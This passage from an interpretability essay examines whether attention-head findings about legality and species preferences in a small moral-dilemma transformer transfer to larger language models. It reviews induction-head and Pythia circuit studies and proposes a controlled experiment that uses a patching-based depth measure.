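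Both measures concern what an observer can read from the hidden states. The study also added moral directions to those states and recorded how the models' answers to a moral questionnaire changed. The most effective layers for this were mostly in the middle or later part of the models, a range too broad to confirm either set of peaks. The directions represent kinds of wrongdoing, so they are only loosely comparable to preferences between criminals and other people or between humans and cats.

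The interventions show that instruction tuning can have opposite effects in different model families. A push of the same relative size changed the questionnaire answers more after tuning in Llama-3.1-8B (a slope of 1.42, up from 0.41) and Mistral-7B (2.62, up from 0.13). In the four Qwen models, tuning reduced the effect by a factor of about two to four. The strength of an effect in an untuned model may therefore be a poor guide to its strength in the tuned version. The location may be more stable. Liga and colleagues found that the distribution of effects over heads correlated at 0.87 to 0.97 between base and tuned versions of the same model.

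### Mechanisms that do recur at larger sizes

The best-known success is the induction head, which Elhage and colleagues described in transformers with only two layers. It continues repeated sequences, so if a text contains "Mary Smith" and later "Mary" again, it makes "Smith" more likely to come next. The mechanism they described needs two layers. A head in the earlier layer adds to each token some information about the token before it, so "Smith" is marked as following "Mary". When "Mary" appears again, a head in the later layer looks for a token marked this way and copies "Smith".

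Induction heads also appear in much larger models. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work by Olsson and others, which found that these heads emerge after roughly two to five billion tokens of training at every model size. It reports the same result in Pythia, a family of language models trained on the same text in many sizes. The way of combining two heads carried over to these models, but the heads can be in any two layers, as long as one comes after the other.

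Tigges and colleagues followed circuits through 300 billion tokens of training in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They used four tasks, including choosing "he" or "she" for a person named earlier. At each saved stage of training, they searched for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80 percent of the model's performance. Individual heads sometimes took on a role and later lost it without a drop in performance. In the name-completion task, which they examined most closely, the overall algorithm stayed the same through training and was similar across very different model sizes. Larger models tended to have larger circuits.

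A head's label was a less dependable guide to its effect on the answer. Copy-suppression heads lower the probability of words that have already appeared. In the original name-completion circuit, found in GPT-2 small, they reduced the probability of the right name. In Pythia, the same behavior helped, because both names were already likely when the information reached these heads, and the heads lowered the probability of the one that had appeared more often.

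These results support transfer from small models to larger ones under favourable conditions. The researchers chose tasks that even small models could learn, and all the models had the same training text and nearly the same design, so they differed mainly in size. The moral model, by contrast, differs from a language model in size, training data and design. The pronoun task is the closest to social bias, but it concerns the gender usually associated with a name. MLP blocks do most of the computation for that task, so a map of attention heads alone would miss much of the circuit.

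A small model must also be able to perform the task to be a useful guide to larger ones. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compared five Pythia models, and the smallest, with 70 million parameters, differed from the others on several measures. It was also much less accurate on the task, scoring 30 to 67 percent while the others scored at least 92.9 percent. The moral model has almost 700 times fewer parameters than this smallest Pythia model, but it performs its own task about as well as anyone has managed, so its size is no reason to dismiss it as a guide to that task. It is still unclear how closely the task resembles reading and answering a moral dilemma in words.

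*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* examined how Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, chooses the letter of the right answer in multiple-choice questions. Activation patching and related methods still worked at this size and identified a small set of important heads and MLP blocks. Explaining what the heads represented was harder. Some seemed to encode an option's place in the list, such as third, but this only partly explained their behaviour when the researchers replaced the usual letters with random ones.

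### What to take from the two-layer model

The methods are the safest thing to carry over to larger models. Researchers can develop patching tests and controls on the moral model, where they can check every combination of components, and then apply them to a larger model, where they cannot. A method that fails on a model with four attention heads is probably unreliable on one with a thousand. Success on the small model is weaker evidence about the larger one, because larger models contain more backup components and more features that share the same neurons.

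Goel and colleagues propose that the small model assembles facts about individuals before it compares the groups. Researchers can test whether larger models do the same without assuming any layer number. Larger models may also use similar kinds of algorithm. For example, a language model might add up values for the people on each side and apply a separate rule when humans are on one side and animals on the other. This would explain a pattern of choices that both models share, but only interventions could confirm that the larger model computes them this way.

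"Layer 0, head 1" has no counterpart in a larger model. Even in a retrained copy of the same network, the head number is arbitrary and the layer may change. The published result is therefore no reason to clamp head 1 of layer 0 in a language model rather than any other head.

### An experiment to test transfer

To test whether the legality and species result carries over to larger models, researchers would need to change one obstacle at a time. A practical design would use the same dilemmas in every condition and train 20 networks per condition, each from different random starting weights.

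| Comparison | Obstacle it tests |
|---|---|
| 2, 4, 8 and 12 layers, all with character tokens | Depth |
| Character tokens and written dilemmas, at the same depth | Input |
| The same 12-layer language model with and without pretraining | Training |
| The 20 networks within each condition | Multiple solutions |

A 12-layer version of the moral model with a width of 64 would still take little compute to train, because it has about 600,000 parameters, less than one percent of the smallest Pythia model. The test of pretraining could use the 12-layer Pythia model, which has 160 million parameters. Its developers released saved copies from throughout training, including one from before the first step, so a researcher can train both the untrained and the fully trained copy on the moral dilemmas. The 20 runs in the pretrained condition would all start from the same weights, so they would differ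 only in their training on the dilemmas.

The measurement has to work at any depth. Take a network with $L$ layers and a pair of dilemmas that differ only in whether three people are criminals or ordinary men. Patch the read-out token's hidden state after $l$ layers from the criminals run into the run with the men, and let $r_l$ be the recovery. The read-out token starts with the same vector in both runs, so $r_0 = 0$. After the last layer it determines the answer, so $r_L = 1$. The average relative depth at which the preference reaches this token is

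$$D = \sum_{l=1}^{L} \frac{l-\tfrac{1}{2}}{L}\,\big(r_l - r_{l-1}\big)$$

If a four-layer network has recoveries of 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 1, then $D$ is 0.30, which means that the deciding information reaches the read-out token mostly in the first half of the network. $D$ shows when this information arrives, but later layers may still turn it into a preference. Patching only the read-out token is practical for written dilemmas because the two texts can differ in length.

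Before training the networks, the researcher should write down what each version of the hypothesis predicts. The table shows three versions, all of which assume the two-layer result is correct.

| What carries over | Legality, 2 layers | Species, 2 layers | Legality, 12 layers | Species, 12 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative depth | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Layer number | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
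| First layer and last layer | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.04 | 0.96 |

The main prediction would be the one all three versions share, that $D$ is lower for legality than for species. If both orders were equally likely, legality would have the lower $D$ in at least 15 of 20 networks only about 2 percent of the time. The values of $D$ in the deeper networks would then help decide between the rows. The comparison should start with the 20 two-layer networks, because the published result rests on attention weights. If patching does not reproduce the order in those networks, there is no result to transfer to deeper ones.

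The deeper networks may be hard to interpret. A third layer barely improved the original model's accuracy, so a 12-layer network could do nearly all its computation in a few layers, and different networks might use different layers. If so, $D$ would vary widely between random starts, and an average over the 20 networks would describe none of them, so the researcher should report each network separately. The training data should also include the artificial attributes proposed earlier, the red and blue hats, to show whether any order depends on comparing groups or only on how strongly an attribute predicts the players' choices.

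The written dilemmas should vary whether each character is named or described. One version could use "a criminal" and "a cat", another could replace the criminal with "a man who robbed a bank", and a third could keep "a criminal" but replace the cat with "a pet that purrs". A preference that depends on a description may form later in the network, because the network has to combine several words first. If the legality preference forms first when the text names the criminal and describes the cat, and the species preference forms first when the text does the reverse, the order depends on the wording and not on whether the preference concerns legality or species.
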